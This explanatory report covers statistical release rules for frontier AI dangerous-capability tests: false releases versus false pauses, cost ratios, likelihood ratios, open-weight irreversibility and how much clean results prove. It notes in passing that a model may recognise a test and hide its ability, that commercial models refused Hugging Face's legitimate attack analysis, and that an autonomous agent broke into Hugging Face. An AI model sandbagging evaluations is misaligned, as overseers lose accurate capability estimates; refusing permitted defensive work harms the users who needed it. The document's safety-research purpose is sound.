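# Release decision rules for dangerous capability evaluations when errors have unequal costs

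## What is a release decision rule, and what two mistakes can it make?

A release decision rule is a procedure for using test results about an AI model to decide whether, and on what terms, to release it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that contain such rules in some form. Each framework names abilities that the company considers too dangerous to make publicly available without strong protections, such as helping someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. The company then tests its most capable models for those abilities. Some rules use a numerical threshold that the company sets before testing, while others leave much more to the judgment of the people who approve the release. Either kind can make the mistake of letting a dangerous model out or of holding back one that was safe to release.

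### What the tests look like

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The evaluations that take the least work compare a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, using their scores on standard question sets. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on current practice, developers also test for particular skills that experts believe an attacker must have to succeed, and sometimes simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish.

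Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an expensive biological test, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

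In a cyber example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

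### From a score to a decision

These numbers alone don't justify releasing or withholding a model. The developer first has to estimate what the model could do outside the test, and the score can be a poor guide to that. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. That result alone would suggest a clear benefit in the laboratory too, but Hong and colleagues did not find one in the completion of the core tasks.

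The cyber results should be read with the same care. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network in every completed run, although no one had deliberately planted a way in. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) notes that the models' real ability might be lower than this suggests, because nobody was defending the network and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Their real ability might also be higher, because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it could have improved the result. Testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and when it falls short, the score understates the danger.

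Next, the developer compares the estimate with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Where to set the threshold depends on who might use the model and what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some believable route to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a novice, who has no centrifuges, but it may do a good deal for a state that already has a nuclear industry.

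In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions (to selected users, say, or behind stronger safeguards), test further, or pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which the whole process took a few days. The company's "Critical" threshold for cyber includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and its tests of Astra, then unreleased, that it could not rule out that level of ability. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

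Acting on a test result can also lead to more testing. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe how Amazon tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They found that it helped materially only in the radiological domain. Amazon added protective training and updated its content filter, and the model was back under the threshold in a second round of the same tests.

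### The two mistakes

A model's true capability is either above or below the threshold. Nobody observes it directly, so the release decision can be wrong.

| True state of the model | Released without the required safeguards | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | **False release** | Correct pause |
| Below the threshold | Correct release | **False pause** |

Some actions fall between releasing a model and pausing. Releasing a model above the threshold with the safeguards the framework requires is not a false release if the safeguards work. Delaying a model below the threshold for extra testing amounts to a short false pause.

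The public bears the harm from a false release, while a false pause costs the developer revenue and deprives users of the model's benefits, which in cyber security may include defending networks. CSIS warns against restricting cyber-capable models too tightly because defenders need them before attackers get them. Still, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an unnecessary test. The cost ratio (L) expresses that judgment as a number, the cost of a false release divided by the cost of a false pause.

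Both mistakes are also hard to learn from, because a released model above the threshold may be in use for months before anyone misuses it, and nobody sees what a withheld model would have done.

### A small example with numbers

Suppose a developer hires a team to spend a week trying to make a model carry out a simulated attack. With a model above the threshold, the team would succeed 90% of the time. With a model below it, the team would succeed 10% of the time, through luck or because the simulation is easier than the real thing. The rule is to release the model if the team fails and withhold it if the team succeeds.

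A hypothesis is a statement about the true state that data can support or undermine. The two hypotheses here are "the model is above the threshold" and "the model is below it". An error rate is how often the rule makes the wrong decision when a given hypothesis is true. This rule releases 10% of the models above the threshold and holds back 10% of those below it. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, here 90%.

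The likelihood ratio measures how far one result should shift the developer's belief. It is the probability of the result if the model is above the threshold, divided by its probability if the model is below. For a clean result (the team never succeeded), it is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds, before testing, that the model is above the threshold) by this ratio gives the odds after testing. Even odds become 1 to 9, a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold. With the same test and error rates, a developer who started at 4 to 1, because the previous model had come very close, ends at 4 to 9, a 31% chance.

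The sharp test below uses the success rates just given. Kaur (2026) also uses these rates for illustration in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The other two rows are hypothetical. All three rows start from even odds.

| Test | Success if above | Success if below | Chance model is above, after a success | Chance model is above, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
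| Easy | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Demanding | 36% | 5% | 88% | 40% |

The easy test resembles a biology quiz. Almost any dangerous model would pass it, but so would many harmless ones. This is why Righetti, cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), argues that a model that fails a dangerous capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

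With the demanding test, a success is alarming but a failure means little, since most dangerous models would fail too. Laboratory trials can easily turn out to be this demanding. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises caution about negative results from simulated attacks, the most realistic tests it describes.

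### Who has to prove what

Statistical tests usually start from an assumption, the null hypothesis, and keep it unless the data are strong evidence against it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, treats this assumption as equivalent to a legal presumption. An auditor can presume that a system complies with a requirement until the evidence shows otherwise, or presume that it does not, and this choice determines who has the burden of proof.

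The rule's starting presumption matters most when the test is weak, because the same result can then support either decision. Suppose the laboratory trial, in which nine of 153 people succeeded, were the only evidence on an unreleased model whose developer had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate. If the rule presumes the model safe, the developer looks for a statistically significant benefit from AI, finds none, and releases the model. If the rule presumes the model dangerous, the developer has to show that a doubling is implausible, which the trial cannot do. It estimated the ratio between the two success rates at 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Because that interval includes a doubling, the developer does not release the model.

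Both starting points are in use. Gupta and colleagues presume that the model gives no material help. To conclude otherwise, they require a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, and that covers at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The difference must appear both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Each condition guards against a false pause, but at a given sample size each also makes a false release more likely. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but the result did not meet all the conditions. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" reflects the opposite starting point, because doubt about the model leads to tighter controls.

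The presumption also changes what a developer gains from good testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* discusses a New York City law on bias audits of hiring software, which calls for statistically significant results without stating the presumption. If the software counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise, employers do best to hand over as little data as possible. A developer that tests its own models under a presumption of safety faces a similar temptation to run small trials, since they seldom find anything. A significant result can justify rejecting the starting assumption, but a non-significant result does not confirm it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-launch trial of whether the model gave a novice more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, another AI model, did. The result was not statistically significant, and the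 developer treated it as one input among several, which is about as much weight as it deserved.

Presuming danger can also lead to mistakes. If no affordable test could clear a model, the rule pauses every model, including those below the threshold.

### Why the text avoids "type I" and "type II"

A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. Authors choose different null hypotheses, so the same mistake can be type I in one paper and type II in another. Kaur's null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable, so releasing a dangerous model is a type II error. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for certifying language models, treats certifying an unreliable model as a type I error. A promise to keep the type I error rate below 5% could therefore mean that a developer will rarely release a dangerous model, or that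 it will rarely hold back a safe one. "False positive" is ambiguous in the same way, but "false release" and "false pause" mean the same thing under either null hypothesis.

### Why the real problem is harder than one test

Developers test for several kinds of harm and take many measurements for each. Gupta and colleagues, for example, graded each stage of plans in four domains on accuracy, completeness, likelihood of success and other measures. Each additional comparison can introduce another error, and whether this adds false releases or false pauses depends on how the rule combines the results.

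The testing also has to continue indefinitely. AISI's reports on The Last Ones and on the harder network came eight months apart, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to break the harder network. People find better ways to use a model after its release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. Successive models can also score close to a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites Anthropic's trials of how much its models improved experts' biological protocols, where the threshold was a factor of 2. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful, but it may have recognised the test and underperformed.

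A model capable of the worst harms may cause them only rarely. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred, a test of 520 independent prompts has only a 0.5% chance of finding no dangerous answers. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is 59%.

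## How should the costs of the two mistakes set the bar for release?

To minimize its expected cost, a developer should release a model only if the probability that it is above the threshold is at most 1/(1 + L), where L is the cost ratio. If a false pause costs one unit, a false release costs L units. The probability, after testing, that the model is above the threshold is p. Releasing the model without the required safeguards costs L units with probability p, so the expected cost is pL. Holding it back costs one unit with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. The expected cost of release is no higher than that of holding back when pL ≤ 1 − p, which means the odds p/(1 − p) can be at most 1/L. If L is 100, the highest acceptable odds are 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

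Kaur turns this limit on the odds into a limit on the test result. Since a test result multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, the developer should release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

A smaller ratio is stronger evidence that the model is below the threshold. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the bar is 0.01, so the result must be at least 100 times as probable from a model below the threshold as from one above it. If the developer initially puts the chance that the model is above the threshold at 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the bar relaxes to 0.09. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same 1/(1 + cost ratio) cutoff in medicine, to decide which donated kidneys should leave the normal order of allocation.

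The table gives the highest likelihood ratio that permits release.

| Cost ratio (highest acceptable p) | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 10 (9.1%) | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| L = 100 (1.0%) | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| L = 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

The prior matters about as much as the cost ratio. Raising the prior from 10% to 50% tightens the bar ninefold, nearly as much as multiplying L by ten.

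With the sharp test from the previous section (success rates of 90% and 10%), a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, or 0.11, which narrowly misses the bar for L = 100 and a 10% prior. A second clean result, from a new team starting from scratch, lowers the combined ratio to 1/81, which meets the bar. With even prior odds, the developer would need a third clean result. In the top left cell, the test is not worth paying for, because even a success, with a ratio of 9, would not be enough to stop the release.

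### Rules that do without a prior

A developer may have no good way to estimate the prior and has a motive to guess low. Two other rules don't require a prior.

Under a capped-error rule, the developer first fixes the highest false-release rate it will accept, say 5% of models above the threshold. It then picks the rule with the fewest false pauses among those that meet the cap. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best such rule also compares the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. The cap determines the cutoff, so the rule doesn't use L or the prior.

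Under the minimax criterion, the developer calculates each possible release rule's average cost if the model is above the threshold and its average cost if the model is below it. The developer then chooses the rule for which the larger of the two averages is smallest.

Suppose three teams independently run the sharp test, and L is 100. The costs below are in units of one false pause.

| Release if | False-release rate | False-pause rate | Expected cost, prior 50% | Expected cost, prior 1% | Worst-case cost |
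|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| No team succeeds | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| At most one succeeds | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.41 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| At most two succeed | 27.1% | 0.1% | 13.6 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 50 | 1 | 100 |

With a 5% cap, the developer releases if at most one team succeeds, regardless of the prior. This rule has the lowest expected loss when only 1% of models are above the threshold. If half of models are above it, the expected loss is more than seven times that of requiring three clean results. The minimax rule requires three clean results because that keeps the worst-case expected loss down to 0.27.

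A cap also implies an unstated judgment about costs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines the prior odds and the cost ratio into a single product, which sets how much weight false acceptances should get relative to false rejections. In the three-team example, releasing after one success has the lowest cost only if that product is between 1/9 and 9. A developer that thinks the odds are even and adopts the 5% cap is therefore acting, perhaps without intending to, as if a false release were at most nine times as bad as a false pause.

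The expected-cost rule is the best of the three when people can defend at least rough ranges for L and the prior, because it uses what they know, such as how close the previous model came to the threshold. A cap suits a regulator that has to hold many developers to one standard and does not trust their priors. The regulator can estimate the false-release rate by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. But the cap only limits the share of dangerous models that get released. The share of released models that are dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are among those tested. With the 2.8% rule, about 0.03% of released models would be dangerous if 1% of all tested models were, and about 10% if 80% were.

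Minimax makes most sense for a capability so new that no prior is credible. It still requires a value for L, and it ignores good evidence, so a tiny model that nobody believes to be dangerous would face the same test as a frontier one. It can also be extremely cautious. In this example, once L passes 1,000, the minimax choice among these five rules is never to release, even after three clean results.

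### What goes into each cost

The cost of a false release is the extra harm expected from releasing the model rather than holding it back. The worst imaginable outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model above the threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. If wrongly holding back a safe model costs $100 million, L, the ratio of the two costs, is 100. Doubling either the damage or the chance of an attack doubles L. Deaths are irreversible and harder to price than property damage, so many people would want to set L higher than economic losses alone imply.

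A false pause can prevent substantial defensive work in cyber security. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) run on its own machines.

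If an equivalent model will soon be available elsewhere, a false release adds harm for less time, but a false pause also deprives users for less time, so L may rise or fall. Commey cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the leading open-weight models perform about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from AISI's previous estimate of six to ten months. Attackers may not catch up at the same speed, because they need to be able to run a model and mount an attack, not just have its weights.

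Subtracting the risk that rivals would create anyway can be dangerous. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that developers measure added risk against different baselines, including competitors' models and their own previous ones. If each developer adds only a little to the existing risk, the total can keep rising without any single release looking unacceptable.

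### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded weights. Suppose the harm from a model above the threshold builds up evenly over two years, and the developer would notice and withdraw a hosted model after one month. A false release then does 24 times as much harm with open weights. If L is 10 for the hosted version, it is 240 for the open one, and the highest acceptable probability that the model is above the threshold falls from 9.1% to 0.4%. The advantage of hosting depends on the developer noticing in time, and it disappears if one early misuse does most of the damage.

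Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose another month of testing would settle whether the model is above the threshold, and that the month costs one twelfth as much as a full false pause. Publishing the weights today has an expected cost of pL. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p)/12, because the delay is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold. The developer should publish today only if the odds that the model is above the threshold are at most 1/(12L). With L = 100, that is 1 to 1,200, compared with 1 to 100 under the ordinary bar. A model with a 0.5% chance of being above the threshold meets the ordinary bar, but publishing it today would have an expected cost of 0.5 units, against 0.08 for waiting.

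Economists call this gain from keeping a choice open "option value". It is smaller if the extra month would teach the developer little, or if the model is hosted, since the developer can then learn from real use and still change its mind. Developers have differed widely in how long they wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights. According to Commey, OpenAI waited 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2, Moonshot waited 11 days for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek published R1 on the day it was announced.

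### Two models of the release decision

Two papers from 2026 try to work out these costs in more detail. Commey compares four policies for a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders:

- keep it behind a controlled service;
- give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately with safeguards;
- publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

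Withholding a model delays some people more than others. A state agency or a criminal group may be able to steal the weights, copy the model by training on its outputs, or use a foreign equivalent, while defenders with few resources often can't. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute after a random time, on average 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, a sophisticated attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender 50%. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to defenders' capabilities than to sophisticated attackers'. But it also helps opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have almost no access.

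Commey then adds up the benefits and harms over time, discounting later ones, and subtracts a one-time penalty from open weights because they can't be recalled. With the main set of inputs, giving defenders a head start scores highest, followed closely by safeguarded open weights. The best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey considered only head starts of up to two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

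When Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations, safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access did best in only 2.5% of combinations in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share also rose from 7.7% with narrow ranges for all the inputs to 32.3% with wide ones. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. But they make it hard to defend a general rule that withholding is always the cautious option, or that openness always helps defenders.

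Landolt and colleagues use a game-theoretic model that focuses on timing. The lab first decides how long defenders will have exclusive access. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker needs only a working exploit, which it can build after finding the flaw itself or by studying the patch. Each side has a fixed chance of completing a step each week. Nobody has measured those chances, so the researchers had five AI-simulated security experts estimate them from benchmark results for five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview.

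Giving both sides a better model at the same time hardly helped the defender. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 while the defender's losses stayed almost the same. Giving defenders a head start did help. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which brought the attack frequency back down to 0.27. When the estimated chances were redrawn 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

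The 168-day figure is much less certain than the direction of the result. No public data exist on what delay costs a lab, so the authors chose a value, and a higher one would shorten the window. They also assume that the attacker stays one model generation behind until the window closes. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier, so an attacker might well have a substitute by then. Commey's model allows for substitutes, and in it a head start can quickly lose its value. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year window has only an 11% chance of protecting a given defender before attackers have a substitute.

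Both papers assume that everyone knows what the model can do, so they can help a developer estimate the costs of its mistakes but not p. Their conclusions also depend on defenders being able to use access for protection, as they can by patching software. This makes the papers a poor guide for biological weapons, for which there is no equivalent patch.

### What if nobody knows L or the prior?

Nobody can measure L precisely, and the prior is partly guesswork, but rough estimates are often enough to make the decision. Suppose the advisers on the three-team test disagree, with estimates of L between 20 and 500 and priors between 10% and 50%. Multiplying L by the prior odds gives a product between about 2 and 500. If all three teams fail, release has the lower expected loss as long as the product is at most 729, so everyone should agree to release. If two or three teams succeed, everyone should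 agree to withhold. The disagreement matters only if exactly one team succeeds, which happens with 24% of models below the threshold and 3% of those above. Further testing is then usually sensible.

For other decisions, where estimates of L differ by a factor of thousands, ranges will do little to settle whether to release. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. They describe an alternative from climate planning called robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures, but say its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

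Ziosi and colleagues draw on 2024 work by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who recommend a compromise in which companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide releases directly. A developer following this advice would debate L when writing its framework, months before a particular launch depends on the answer.

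Capability thresholds can easily lose their connection to harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that thresholds often leave out the surrounding circumstances, such as who is likely to attack, and that companies often omit the safety margin required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The margin is supposed to cover weak elicitation, improvements after testing and safeguards that attackers get around. A developer using the expected-cost rule could build in a margin by setting L or the prior above its best guess.

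A release decision implies a range for L even when the developer refuses to estimate it. Anyone who releases a model believing there is a 5% chance that it is above the threshold has acted as if L were 19 or less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds makes the related point that without thresholds fixed in advance, safety decisions may become more ad hoc and the trade-offs harder to weigh.

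### Does a very large L forbid every release?

As L grows, the bar approaches zero. No finite amount of testing produces a likelihood ratio of zero, so if a false release were infinitely bad, the developer could never release anything. But other industries that can cause catastrophes do not treat them as infinitely bad. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

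Good tests make a large but finite L less of an obstacle. Starting from even odds, the sharp test needs three independent clean results for L = 100, five for L = 10,000 and seven for L = 1,000,000. These counts hold only if the results are independent. If the model recognises that it is being tested and hides its ability, seven teams can all miss it for the same reason, and the seventh clean result adds almost nothing. Testing for rare harms can require an impractical number of prompts at a much lower L.

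When no affordable test can meet the bar, holding the model back may be right. The developer can also relax the bar by adding safeguards or restricting access, which lower the cost of a mistake. It should not lower L merely because the result is inconvenient.

### Who should set L?

A developer that sets its own L has a conflict of interest. Suppose that L is 100 for society as a whole, but the developer would bear only 5% of the harm from a false release and the whole cost of a false pause. Its private L is then 5, and under the formula the highest probability of danger it would accept rises from 1% to 17%. If its users bore half the cost of a false pause, its private L would be 10 and the limit about 9%.

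A lab's own interests might also lead it to restrict a model more than the public would want. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives the developer usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. But Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the lab in their model, which weighs its own cost of delay against the defender's welfare, can choose a head start that is too short for society.

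Much of the published work therefore recommends that someone other than the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, requires the acceptable failure rate to come from outside the developer, after public deliberation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns the task to regulators acting through democratic processes. Until regulators do this, it recommends that developers state explicitly how much risk they accept, because the choice is now implicit in their safeguards and most outsiders can't see it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

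Developers know the most about their models, which helps them estimate the prior and the likelihood ratio, but it gives them no special authority to decide how many months of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given chance of mass harm. Their knowledge is still a better argument for leaving the decision with them than the claim that it may be too early for anyone else to set a numerical threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD account of discussions around the AI Action Summit, reports that some participants answered that claim by saying the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

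Consultation on such questions is feasible. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds for their *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, and also held a public consultation. Developers have been slower to consult others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk would be acceptable, so it gave that company's framework a score of zero on this point.

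Even without a regulator, a developer could publish the L and the prior odds behind each decision. Kaur's proposed reporting template for clean results includes both. Outsiders who disagreed with the figures could then substitute their own and see whether the model should still have been released.

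## How much does a clean test result prove?

A clean result puts an upper limit on how often a model does something dangerous, and more trials tighten the limit. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three). After 520 clean trials, it is 0.57%. After ten clean trials, a realistic number for a long simulated cyber attack, it is 26%.

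This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, which would also depend on the prior. It means that a model at or above the bound would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time. Kaur gives the chance of a clean result for a range of true rates and test sizes:

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
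| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester needs 299 trials to keep the chance of missing a behaviour below 5% if it occurs in 1% of trials, 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%, and 29,956 if it occurs in 0.01%.

### Kaur's limit on the evidence

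The release rule from the previous section uses a likelihood ratio, so it also matters how often an acceptable model would produce a clean result. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers at rate p with one that gives them half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a developer who started at even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at 43% after a clean result.

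Kaur defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean result, it is the ratio above at the largest n the budget allows. Reanalysing the same results can't raise it. A developer can count borderline answers as harmful, which raises the rate and makes it easier to test, but the test then covers a milder kind of harm.

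If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to meet that standard and two weaker ones.

| Harm rate | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials. On that assumption, a clean result on a fixed set of prompts can't even halve the odds of a harm rate of 0.001%, so the developer needs some other kind of evidence. The numbers also depend on what harm rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, 459 trials would be enough at a rate of 1%, instead of 915.

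When harmful answers are common, seeing only one in a test can be reassuring. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate would give two or three. A single harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15 for the higher rate relative to the lower. A clean result favours the lower rate more strongly, with a ratio of 0.07. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful answer favours the higher rate, with a ratio of 1.54. This reasoning doesn't apply when testers want to know whether the model can do something at all. In that case, one reproducible success is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't.

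Kaur also used simulations to estimate how often each of eight public test suites would detect a halving of the harm rate. At a starting rate of 1%, the chance of detecting this ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Showing that a single model's harm rate is below 1% takes fewer prompts. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 needed, but none has enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

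The audit compares the suites by size and is a poor guide to their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the number of prompts was the only input that differed between suites. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless questions that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the limit assumes roughly independent trials. Kaur says the most important open question about the result is whether an adaptive search for rare harms might do better than a fixed set of prompts.

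### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine learning conference ICML, presumes that a model is dangerous until testing shows otherwise. The tester chooses a threshold success rate and concludes that the model is below it only if a model at the threshold would be very unlikely to succeed so few times. The paper derives exact tests of this kind and a sequential version that can need fewer trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the accompanying claims that a capability was absent.

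They also calculate power, here the chance that a model below the threshold passes. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at it. The developer could require 299 trials with no successes, but a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would pass only 74% of the time. If the developer ran 473 trials and allowed one success, the false-release rate would still be 5%, but the same model would pass 92% of the time. Requiring a perfect record can therefore cause many false pauses that a somewhat longer test would avoid.

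### Why the number of trials overstates the evidence

Trials are rarely independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The design effect measures how much information is lost as a result, by dividing the actual variance of an estimate by the variance it would have if the trials were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups.

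With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then carries as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. The correlation can be much higher. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, ρ is about 0.9. Its several thousand questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

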